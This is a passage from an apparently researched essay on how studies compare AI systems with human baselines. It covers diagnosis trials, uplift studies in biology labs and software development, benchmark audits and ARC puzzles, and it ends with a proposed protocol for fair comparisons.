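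This seems a serious problem, although it is hard to say how much of the 55-point gap it explains. GPT-4 can also write long answers, but it scored only 42% on the same cases, so length alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The graders in the new study also scored only o1-preview's answers, so the gap would include any difference in how strictly the two groups of graders applied the scoring guide. Grading old and new answers together, with a penalty for harmful or wasteful steps, would address both problems. Microsoft's benchmark avoids the problem with long answers because a doctor or AI can give only one final diagnosis and every test adds to the bill.

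### Patients whose diagnosis nobody knew yet

Buckley and colleagues also tested CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, on referral letters for 72 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose illnesses doctors have been unable to diagnose. CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene for 64% of them. In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention the eventual diagnosis, the figure was only 31%, because the task is much harder when the letter doesn't already name the right disease as a possibility.

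No group of doctors worked from the same letters, so there is no human comparison group. CaBot's successes don't show that it outperformed the patients' earlier doctors, because the letters gave it a summary of everything those doctors had found and ruled out. For 46 of the 72 patients, the answer CaBot had to match was only the network's leading hypothesis.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes how Google's AMIE, by then based on Gemini 2.5, interviewed real patients by text before their urgent care appointments at a working clinic. The researchers never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. AMIE also wrote a care plan for each patient. The researchers kept these plans from both patients and doctors, and later compared them with the doctors' own plans.

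The doctors' plans were more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004) than AMIE's. The doctors could draw on the appointment itself and presumably knew which tests and treatments the clinic could readily provide, whereas AMIE had only what the patient had typed. Doctors have these advantages at work, but exams with actors or published cases remove most of them.

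## Uplift trials: when both arms are people and only one has AI

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, both arms were doctors, and the intended difference was that only one group could use GPT-4. Trials like this measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" assumes an improvement, although the effect can also be zero or negative.

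Researchers usually decide at random who gets the AI, so the two groups start out similar. But the result also depends on what the control group, the people without AI, can use instead. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some studies limited the control group to basic internet search, while others let it consult human experts. Access to experts would probably make the same AI look less useful.

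People in the control group may use AI anyway, which researchers call contamination. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group can't easily get the drug. Many search engines now show AI-written answers, so people can break the rules by accident.

Suppose AI raises a user's success rate by $\Delta$ points, a share $c$ of the control group uses it, and a share $u$ of the AI group does not. If everyone who uses it benefits equally, then

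$$\text{measured uplift}=(1-c-u)\,\Delta$$

If the true effect were 20 points, 10% of the control group used AI ($c$) and 15% of the AI group didn't ($u$), the trial would measure an effect of 15 points. Contamination can therefore hide much of an effect, but it can't make a benefit look like a harm unless $c$ and $u$ add up to more than 100%.

Other features of a trial can push the result up or down.

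| Feature of the trial | Likely effect on measured uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control group uses AI | Lowers it | Both groups get some of the benefit |
| AI group has little training or practice | Lowers it | People get less out of the tool |
| Model is old or refuses relevant requests | Lowers it | Current or unrestricted models would help more |
| Heavy AI users refuse to take part | Lowers it | Those who remain probably gain less from AI |
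| People abandon hard tasks when they can't use AI | Lowers it | The slowest results without AI go missing |
| Control group lacks its usual references or colleagues | Raises it | AI replaces help that people would normally have |
| Good answers earn no reward | Probably raises it | Working without AI takes more effort |
| Time is short | Could do either | AI speeds up the start, but people need time to learn to use it |

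### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. (The lead author is not the Hong who wrote about Epoch AI's tests.) The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which model steps in producing a virus.

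The two groups were well matched. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models before random assignment and earned hourly pay, with a bonus for finishing the study. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that can block biology questions. For the control group, the researchers blocked AI websites and the AI overviews in search results. Four of the control group's 76 members later admitted to occasional AI use, which by the formula above would reduce the measured effect by only about 5%.

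Drop-out was also balanced, with 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the control group leaving early or missing too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as not completing the study.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the core set. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

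The more detailed results lean towards a benefit. In cell culture, the core task that most people managed, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.025), though not at the 0.005 level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

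A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore weak evidence of a modest benefit and fairly good evidence against a very large one, at least for novices using the models of the time.

The AI group got new models as they came out, but GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results mostly reflect the models of June 2025. A model can also change without a new name. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests than it did when the researcher's team started designing their own study.

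### Much larger gains on written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains in a study done entirely on computers. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, attempted longer problems, most of them under only one of the two conditions.

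Accuracy was about 5% for people without AI and a little over 17% for people with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | At most 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
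| Main models | o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 series, among others | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among others |
| Control group's access to AI | Blocked on devices and network | Forbidden, with AI search features turned off |
| Pay | Hourly, with a bonus for finishing | Mostly hourly, with no reward for performance |
| Estimated effect | Success rate 1.42 times as high on a typical task | Accuracy about 3.5 times as high |

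The choice of models can't explain much of the difference, because both studies used models from about the same period. The computer-based study left the usual safeguards on, but about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign that the safeguards had hindered them. More time doesn't explain the larger gains in the computer-based study either, since participants in the laboratory study had far longer.

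The tasks themselves are a more likely explanation. A language model can answer a written question by itself, so a participant could do well by copying the answer. Models working alone often did better than people using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for people with AI. In a laboratory, somebody still has to do the work by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In a smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the AI invented details about the equipment, which confused the volunteers.

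Hourly pay may also have increased the measured gain. Zhang and colleagues argue that it gave participants little reason to cheat. But it also gave them little reason to spend an hour researching a hard question without AI, while asking a model takes almost no effort.

The control group's resources mattered on at least one task. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave both groups the key published paper, and the uplift disappeared. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues think having the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. The result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, it suggests that part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help finding the right source.

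### The virologists' baseline

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, expert virologists 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. The well-known claim that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties also comes from this test.

The experts had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. Zhang et al. report that the experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues. This makes the human baseline stronger than the one in Microsoft's diagnosis study, where doctors could not look anything up. The models had no elaborate scaffold and answered from a prompt without worked examples.

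The comparison between novices with AI and experts is less even, because the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, three to six times as long as the experts. Extra time seems to have helped only the people with AI. On most sets of tasks, their scores rose as they worked, while the scores of people without AI hardly changed. The novices' 5.5-point lead over the experts may therefore be partly due to the longer time limit.

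The scoring also makes the experts' knowledge look worse than it is. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones and no others. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get the question right only 22% of the time. Raising 74% to 85% would double the score to 44%. So a large gap between an AI's score and an expert's on this test can reflect a much smaller gap in their accuracy on each statement.

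Most of the questions include images, and some developers test their models only on the text-only questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on these. That is close to the expert score on the full set, so leaving out the questions with images does not change the human baseline much.

The 94% figure compares o3 with individual experts on written questions and does not measure uplift. Participants in the laboratory trial also had access to o3.

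### Experienced developers who took longer with AI

Besides estimating time horizons, METR has run uplift trials with software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Each developer therefore worked under both conditions, which keeps differences in skill from distorting the comparison.

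The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

Contamination can't explain the slowdown. When AI was not allowed, the developers could still use search engines with AI built in, and the researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. The developers also chose not to use AI on about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. By the formula above, these departures from the assigned conditions might shrink an effect by about a fifth, but they would not turn a time saving into a slowdown.

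Lack of practice is a more plausible objection. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and only 44% had used it before, although METR gave them some training. If inexperience were the main problem, the slowdown should have shrunk as they got used to the tool. But excluding each developer's first eight tasks with AI left the slowdown about the same, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use.

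The paper initially reported that the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. A second developer then told METR that they had misreported their experience and had more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks moves the estimate for experienced users to about zero. Both estimates are weak evidence about the effect of long practice, because the group had only one or two people.

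Long practice with AI can also increase measured uplift by making developers worse at working without it. The gap between the two conditions then grows even if they are no faster with AI than before.

### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these results an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

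Some developers refused to join. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true time saving is 25%. If the developer withholds from the trial half of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of about 17%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the developer withholds the tasks before the researchers randomise the rest.

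More tasks can go missing afterwards. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers tend to give up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time savings. However, some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task had taken.

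Methods without a control group avoid some of these problems but give much larger estimates. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been about their own speed.

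### Whose skill with AI should count?

When a trial finds little or no uplift, people often respond that the participants used the AI badly, so the result reflects poor elicitation more than the AI's real ability. There is good evidence that participants leave some of that ability unused. Models alone often beat Zhang and colleagues' participants, and GPT-4 alone beat the doctors who could use it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

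It is less clear that better use would have changed the result. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. That is weak evidence, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

The usual reply is that these trials are meant to study ordinary users. An employer deciding whether to buy an AI tool needs to know what its staff will get out of it, given the mistakes they will make. A government that wants to know what novices can do with AI today should test novices with ordinary skills. On this view, poor elicitation is part of the effect being measured, and giving participants expert coaching would make the trial less realistic.

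This reply works for questions about the present. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that researchers often confuse such questions with the question of how well people would do with a model after several years of getting better at using AI. Somebody deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to answer that question too, and a trial with inexperienced users will probably give too low a figure. The average user also matters less when the concern is deliberate misuse by a few unusually capable people, whom researchers can't recruit.

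In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, writes that its result reflected both what the models could do and how well participants could use them. Righetti thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects, but thinks this one showed that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

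Novices with four hours of training and mid-2025 models rarely completed the core tasks. This finding holds up better than the comparison between the two groups because it doesn't depend on the control group's score. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the tasks, but only 5.2% did, and the upper end of a 95% interval around that rate is about 13%.

Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more training in future trials. Researchers could also randomize the amount of training, giving some people a short course and others several months of practice, to measure how much the users' skill matters. But the models would change over those months. According to Righetti, four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial.

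## How common the imbalances are, and which way they run

The studies described so far published enough detail for readers to see what help each side got. Many studies publish less, so we can't tell from these cases how often comparisons are uneven. Audits, which check a large number of studies against the same list of questions, give a better estimate.

In the most relevant audit, Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation and applied it to 115 human baselines. They conclude that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Even when a study's design is sound, readers can't tell whether people and AI got equal help if the paper describes only one side.

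*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Even if every benchmark that used these methods also had a human baseline, about half of the benchmarks with human baselines would still lack them. These shares are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review gives no separate figures for retries, ensembling or recalibration, so it doesn't show how often only one side benefits from them.

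*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies. About 77% used simulated cases or exam-style questions instead of real patient data, which tends to favour the AI for the reasons given in the section on diagnosis. Even so, the AI outperformed people in only 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, so parity claims are not typical of the field. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30. With 30 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is larger than many of the effects of unequal help.

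### Pooled crowd workers on older language tests

Uneven comparisons between humans and AI predate chatbots. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems outscored people on six of them.

The people got some of the help that AI systems get now. For six of the tests, the organisers gave crowd workers 30 practice examples, kept the workers who scored at or above the median, and took the majority vote of five workers on each question. The systems had specialised training for each test. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading test to $23.75 on others, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the human scores.

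People also answered far fewer questions than the systems did. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the full set, and scored 89.0%, while the best system scored 92.4% on the full set. The choice of questions alone gives the human score a margin of error of about 6 points, so the system's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

### Old models and missing settings

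Many academic papers put the AI at a disadvantage by testing an outdated model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They scored each tested model on Epoch AI's capability index, which sets GPT-5 at 150, and compared it with the best model publicly available at the time of the paper's tests.

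The best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the leading model, and this gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Only about 17% of papers tested the leading model, and about 9% of papers from 2025 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5. The 9% includes papers that mention only "ChatGPT", which the audit usually counted as GPT-3.5.

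The gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay would raise the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay would lower it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. That subset avoids the assumption, but researchers who report their dates may be more careful about which model they use.

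A year of model progress can improve AI forecasts more than recalibration does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a Brier score of 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one tested a year later. This 0.015 improvement is more than twice what either FiveThirtyNine or the AIA Forecaster gained from Platt scaling. A study that used a year-old model without recalibration could therefore understate AI forecasting performance by more than either system gained from scaling.

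Most papers also leave out how they set up the model. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of full texts reported whether a model that could use tools had access to any. Some researchers may have turned on every feature without mentioning it, so missing information doesn't prove that the set-up was weak. The audit recorded eight settings, including prompting, tools and scaffolding, but it did not count retries, ensembling or recalibration separately.

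Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how weak settings might add up by lowering a programming score from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. This drop is not an estimate of the typical loss. Only three of the steps use measurements from the same benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model.

The audit doesn't show that better models would have changed the papers' conclusions. Papers with negative conclusions did not test models further from the frontier than other papers did (estimated difference −0.29 points, 95% interval −0.79 to 0.20). This is only weak evidence that old models had little effect on the conclusions, because papers also differ in how hard their tasks are. The audit also covers evaluations in general, many of which don't compare models with humans.

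About 52.5% of abstracts state their findings about AI or language models in general instead of the model tested, so readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion. For example, a paper can accurately report that doctors outperformed GPT-3.5 but still lead readers to believe that doctors outperform AI in general.

### Letting people reread the question

A dispute about reading comprehension shows how hard it can be to tell whether a comparison favors people or models. In 2024, Dentella and colleagues reported that language models understood short statements less well than people, who scored about 90%. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues suspected that the human participants had looked back at the statement after seeing the question.

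In one comparison, 120 people answered the same items as the models. Half saw the statement and the question together and scored 85.2%. The other half could not return to the statement after seeing the question and scored 73.0%. Falcon-180B-Chat scored 76%, GPT-4 scored 81% and a version of OpenAI's o1 scored 100%. GPT-4 was 4 points behind the people who could reread and 8 points ahead of those who couldn't.

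Goldberg and colleagues regard the second condition as more natural, arguing that people mostly reread a sentence when they have failed to understand it. They conclude that the original study overestimated human comprehension. That condition is reasonable for measuring how well people understand something they hear or read once, but it seems to put them at a disadvantage against a language model, which has the whole statement in its input while it answers. People who can look back at the statement are the closer match, and on that view, people did beat GPT-4, though not o1.

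Their objections to the scoring are stronger. In one item, Mary kissed two people, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, although people who kiss somebody are often kissed back. About 40% of the items used actions of this kind, and people made more errors on them too. When Goldberg and colleagues rescored the models' longer answers, they judged that the original study had marked 25% of them too harshly or wrongly.

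They also looked at the probabilities that Llama 2 70B assigned to possible answers, and the right answer had the higher probability on every item. This shows that the model had more relevant information than its written answers suggested. People did not get this form of elicitation, since nobody can read a participant's probabilities directly.

Other researchers restrict people even more. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), participants saw a sentence one word at a time, two words a second, and then had five seconds to answer a question. Failing to answer in time counted as a wrong answer. This method is sensible for finding out which sentences confuse people, but poor for deciding whether people or models understand sentences better.

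### How a human panel scores 100%

The human baseline can also be too high. ARC Prize tested its puzzles on 407 members of the public (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*) and dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people had at least partly solved within two attempts. This selection produced the human panel's score of 100% mentioned in the first section.

Some very hard puzzles will pass such a test by luck. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle and ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

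$$1-0.9^{10}-10\times0.1\times0.9^{9}\approx 26\%$$

so about a quarter of such puzzles would stay in the benchmark, and the panel would still get full marks on them.

Average performance was much lower. Participants solved 62% of the items they tried in testing, including ones that ARC Prize later dropped. On the final benchmark, the average was 66% by item and 75% by puzzle, but these figures include easy puzzles meant for training. The earlier figure of 53% or lower comes from the set that ARC Prize uses to score AI systems, where nine or ten people tried each puzzle and about 4.8 solved it on average. An AI system that scored 60% on that set would be 40 points behind the human panel but ahead of the average participant.

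The 53% may understate how well people do when they try their hardest. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per puzzle solved, on top of a fee of $115 to $150. The best way to earn more was to skip the hard puzzles, much as METR's contractors had a reason to give up early on difficult tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead of puzzles but has a similar rule. *VISTA* (2026), which introduces a scaffold for playing such games, explains that ten new players tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two finished it. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. An AI that matches the baseline has therefore matched a typical successful player, who may be better than a typical player.

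Some newer benchmarks match the conditions for humans and AI systems much more closely. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. The organisers paid 24 experienced researchers to read about their topic for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same time limit, computing budget and AI programmer as the AI systems. But the baseline for each task is the best of two or more researchers' attempts, which raises the human score, as it did on PaperBench.

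*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about building AI agents for businesses, avoids this problem by comparing its AI system with both people who tried each task. The system did worse than the better person on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead. Both people could use Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main comparisons from earlier sections in which one side had help or information the other lacked. Positive gaps favour the AI, including for Brier scores. The last column gives the gap under the closest match available, which usually removes only one of several differences.

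| Effect of matching | Comparison | Help for the AI | Help for the people | Headline gap | Gap after closer matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | FiveThirtyNine and the Metaculus crowd | Platt scaling | Pooled forecasts | +0.0018 | −0.0047 with neither side scaled |
| Reversed | o1-ioi and the IOI 2024 gold threshold | 10,000 submissions per problem | 50 submissions | About +2 points | About −147 with 50 submissions |
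| Reversed | gpt-oss-120b and the IOI 2025 gold threshold | 5,000 candidates per subtask | Drafts written within five hours a day | +8 points | −106 with 50 candidates |
| Reversed | o4-mini and FrontierMath teams | One attempt | Answers of eight teams combined | −13 points | +3 against the average team |
| Narrowed | AIA Forecaster and superforecasters | Ten runs, a supervisor and Platt scaling | Median of about eight people | +0.0034 | Above 0 but below +0.0034 with both scaled |
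| Narrowed | AI and coached debaters | Full speed and a tested strategy | Pay, preparation and coaching | +4.1 points | 0.0 at human speed and length |
| Narrowed | MAI-DxO and doctors | Simulated panel and several runs | No references or colleagues | +65.6 points | Roughly +50 for plain o3 if doctors had references |
| Narrowed | AMIE and internists | Lists of ten diagnoses | No references | +23.0 points | +14.7 with references |
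| Unchanged | OpenAI and the best ICPC 2025 team | Unknown number of drafts | Three students sharing a computer | +1 problem | +1, whatever the time penalties |
| Unchanged | Developers with and without AI | AI tools and some training | Usual tools | 19% slower with AI | About the same after some practice |
| Unknown | Cassi and superforecasters | Ensemble and recent information | One survey in July 2024 | +1 index point on market questions | Not tested |
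| Unknown | Ten bots and ten Pros, summer 2026 | Selection from 274 bots | Three days and shared comments | −0.26 | Not tested beyond equal pooling |
| Unknown | Claude and paid crowd workers | Knowledge from training | Bonuses but no web search | +7.6 points | Not tested |
| Unknown | Claude and professional fundraisers | Full speed and a tested strategy | Pay and prizes, but no paid preparation | +14.7 pence | Not tested |
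| Unknown | Ultra-CC and the best IOI 2026 student | Up to 1,800 drafts per problem | Drafts written within five hours a day | +37 points | Not tested |
| Unknown | o1 and researchers on PaperBench | Average of three runs | 48 hours and the best of three attempts | −14.8 points | Not tested |
| Unknown | GPT-4 and doctors with references | Prompts written by researchers | About nine minutes per case | +16 points | Not tested |
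| Unknown | o1 and two internists | Text of emergency records | The same text, but no access to patients | +3 to +12 points over the better doctor | Not tested with patients |
| Unknown | o1-preview and doctors on care plans | Answers graded for the new study | Scores from an earlier trial | +55 points | Not tested |
| Unknown | Novices with AI and virologists | Up to 90 minutes per question | 15 to 30 minutes per question | +5.5 points | Not tested |

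Four of the 20 results reversed, but this doesn't mean that a fifth of all parity claims would. The cases were chosen because they are well documented, and a case can leave the "unknown" group only if somebody published the scores needed for a closer match. Researchers who publish such scores may run fairer comparisons than those who don't. They may also publish them because the extra processing made a striking difference. The share of reversals here could therefore be too low or too high.

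The changes in the gaps can't be averaged either. Brier scores, persuasion ratings and olympiad scores use different scales, and even a percentage point means something different for diagnoses than for mathematics problems. But within each case, we can compare the effect of unequal help with the size of the lead. The improvement from Platt scaling was 3.6 times FiveThirtyNine's final lead. The improvement from extra candidates was about 14 times gpt-oss-120b's margin over the gold threshold. Orchestration accounted for only about a tenth of MAI-DxO's lead, so removing it could not have reversed the result.

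Small leads are the most likely to reverse, and developers may produce them by adding attempts or processing until a system passes the human mark. Teams also have less reason to announce a score just below gold than one just above it. This would fit o1-ioi's margin of about two points and Nemotron-Cascade 2's margin of one. It would also make reversals more common among announced successes than among comparisons in general, though nobody appears to have tested this.

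## What a fair comparison requires

Well before language models, people disagreed about how to compare AI with humans fairly. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II in private matches. The version that won could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides. DeepMind then made AlphaStar move a camera around the map, as human players must, and it lost a public match to one of the same players. One match is weak evidence that the camera made the difference, but the change shows that DeepMind took the complaint about the map view seriously.

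*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) also reports the opposite view, from a writer named Huang, who argued that AlphaStar was meant to produce techniques for solving real problems, so exploiting its advantages was good. On this view, only results and cost matter. If running a system 1,000 times and keeping the best answer works and costs less than hiring somebody, users will do it, and a test that forbids it will understate the performance they get.

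The other view is that a claim about ability requires testing humans and AI under similar conditions. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The announcement, reposted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes testing "under the same rules as human contestants", with two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools or internet, and written proofs. These listed conditions do not include how many proofs the system drafted for each problem. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl points out that AI models often write several solutions and select the strongest. Riehl compares this to several students working separately and submitting only their best solution, and thinks human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed it.

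### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on psychology to argue for testing humans and machines under similar conditions. The paper distinguishes competence, what a person, animal or machine knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Infants, for example, stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on something, so they probably drop their toys because of poor motor control, not ignorance of gravity.

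A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore tried to teach one chimpanzee sign language, and it still failed to learn the grammar.

Firestone suggests putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on humans, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. For example, earlier image-recognition networks confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or other objects. People found these answers bizarre, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. The persuasion researchers instead limited the AI to human typing speed and message length.

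Firestone mainly asks whether machines that fail in strange ways might still process information as people do, so the argument needs some adapting for parity claims. It doesn't imply that researchers should remove all post-processing. Platt scaling leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so one could say that it only corrects how the forecaster expresses information it already has. The same is partly true of a majority vote among a model's own answers. But when an official test suite picks the one correct program out of thousands, it supplies information that the model lacked.

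But if recalibration and voting reveal hidden competence in a model, they can do the same for people. Anyone who defends an AI's processed score on these grounds should also want the human score to be processed.

### Evidence for one claim, reported as another

Both views are reasonable, but they suit different claims. "This service forecasts better than our analysts, for less money" is about results in practice, while "this model is a better forecaster than an analyst" is about ability.

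A study can mislead readers if it measures how a product performs in use but reports the result as the model's ability, or the reverse. A score from the best of many attempts may describe a product accurately, but a headline shouldn't present it as the model's skill. The opposite mistake is to find that an AI limited to human typing speed is as persuasive as a human, and infer that it would persuade no more people than a human campaigner in a real text-message campaign.

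Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair comparison between humans and AI is possible, because the two differ too much in body, mind and social surroundings. That seems right for the broad question they ask, whether an AI has human-level intelligence, but these differences matter less for narrower claims. A study can show that one run of a system solved more olympiad problems in five hours than the median contestant, even if the two have little else in common.

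### A protocol

A study that follows these steps can support either kind of claim.

1. State the claim before anyone sees the scores. Name the system, the people, the task and the conditions, say whether the claim concerns ability or results in use, and say what outcome would count against it.

2. Choose people who fit the claim, and enough of them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise choosing novices or experts deliberately and leaving out members of the research team. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five people has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, and the average of 25 people has one of about 4.

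3. Fix each side's budget in a named unit, such as hours, dollars, attempts or tokens. RE-Bench used total hours. Test at more than one budget if possible, because the lead can change hands as the budget grows. Both sides should also answer the same questions in the same format.

4. Give both sides practice, incentives and their usual tools. For people, practice means trial questions with feedback. For an AI, the closest equivalent is the time developers spend improving its prompts and scaffold, so record the hours spent on each side. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot to check that people understand the task and that the pay is reasonable. They also warn about fatigue, which affects people but not algorithms.

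5. Choose the systems and the people by their results on questions that will not count, as FutureEval does for its bot team.

6. Fit any recalibration on separate questions, and apply the same procedure to both sides. The fitted constants can differ, since people and AI may need different corrections. If no earlier human forecasts exist, researchers can split the questions in half, fit the correction on each half and apply it to the other, keeping questions about the same event together.

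7. Report raw and processed scores for both sides, with a margin of error for the gap between them.

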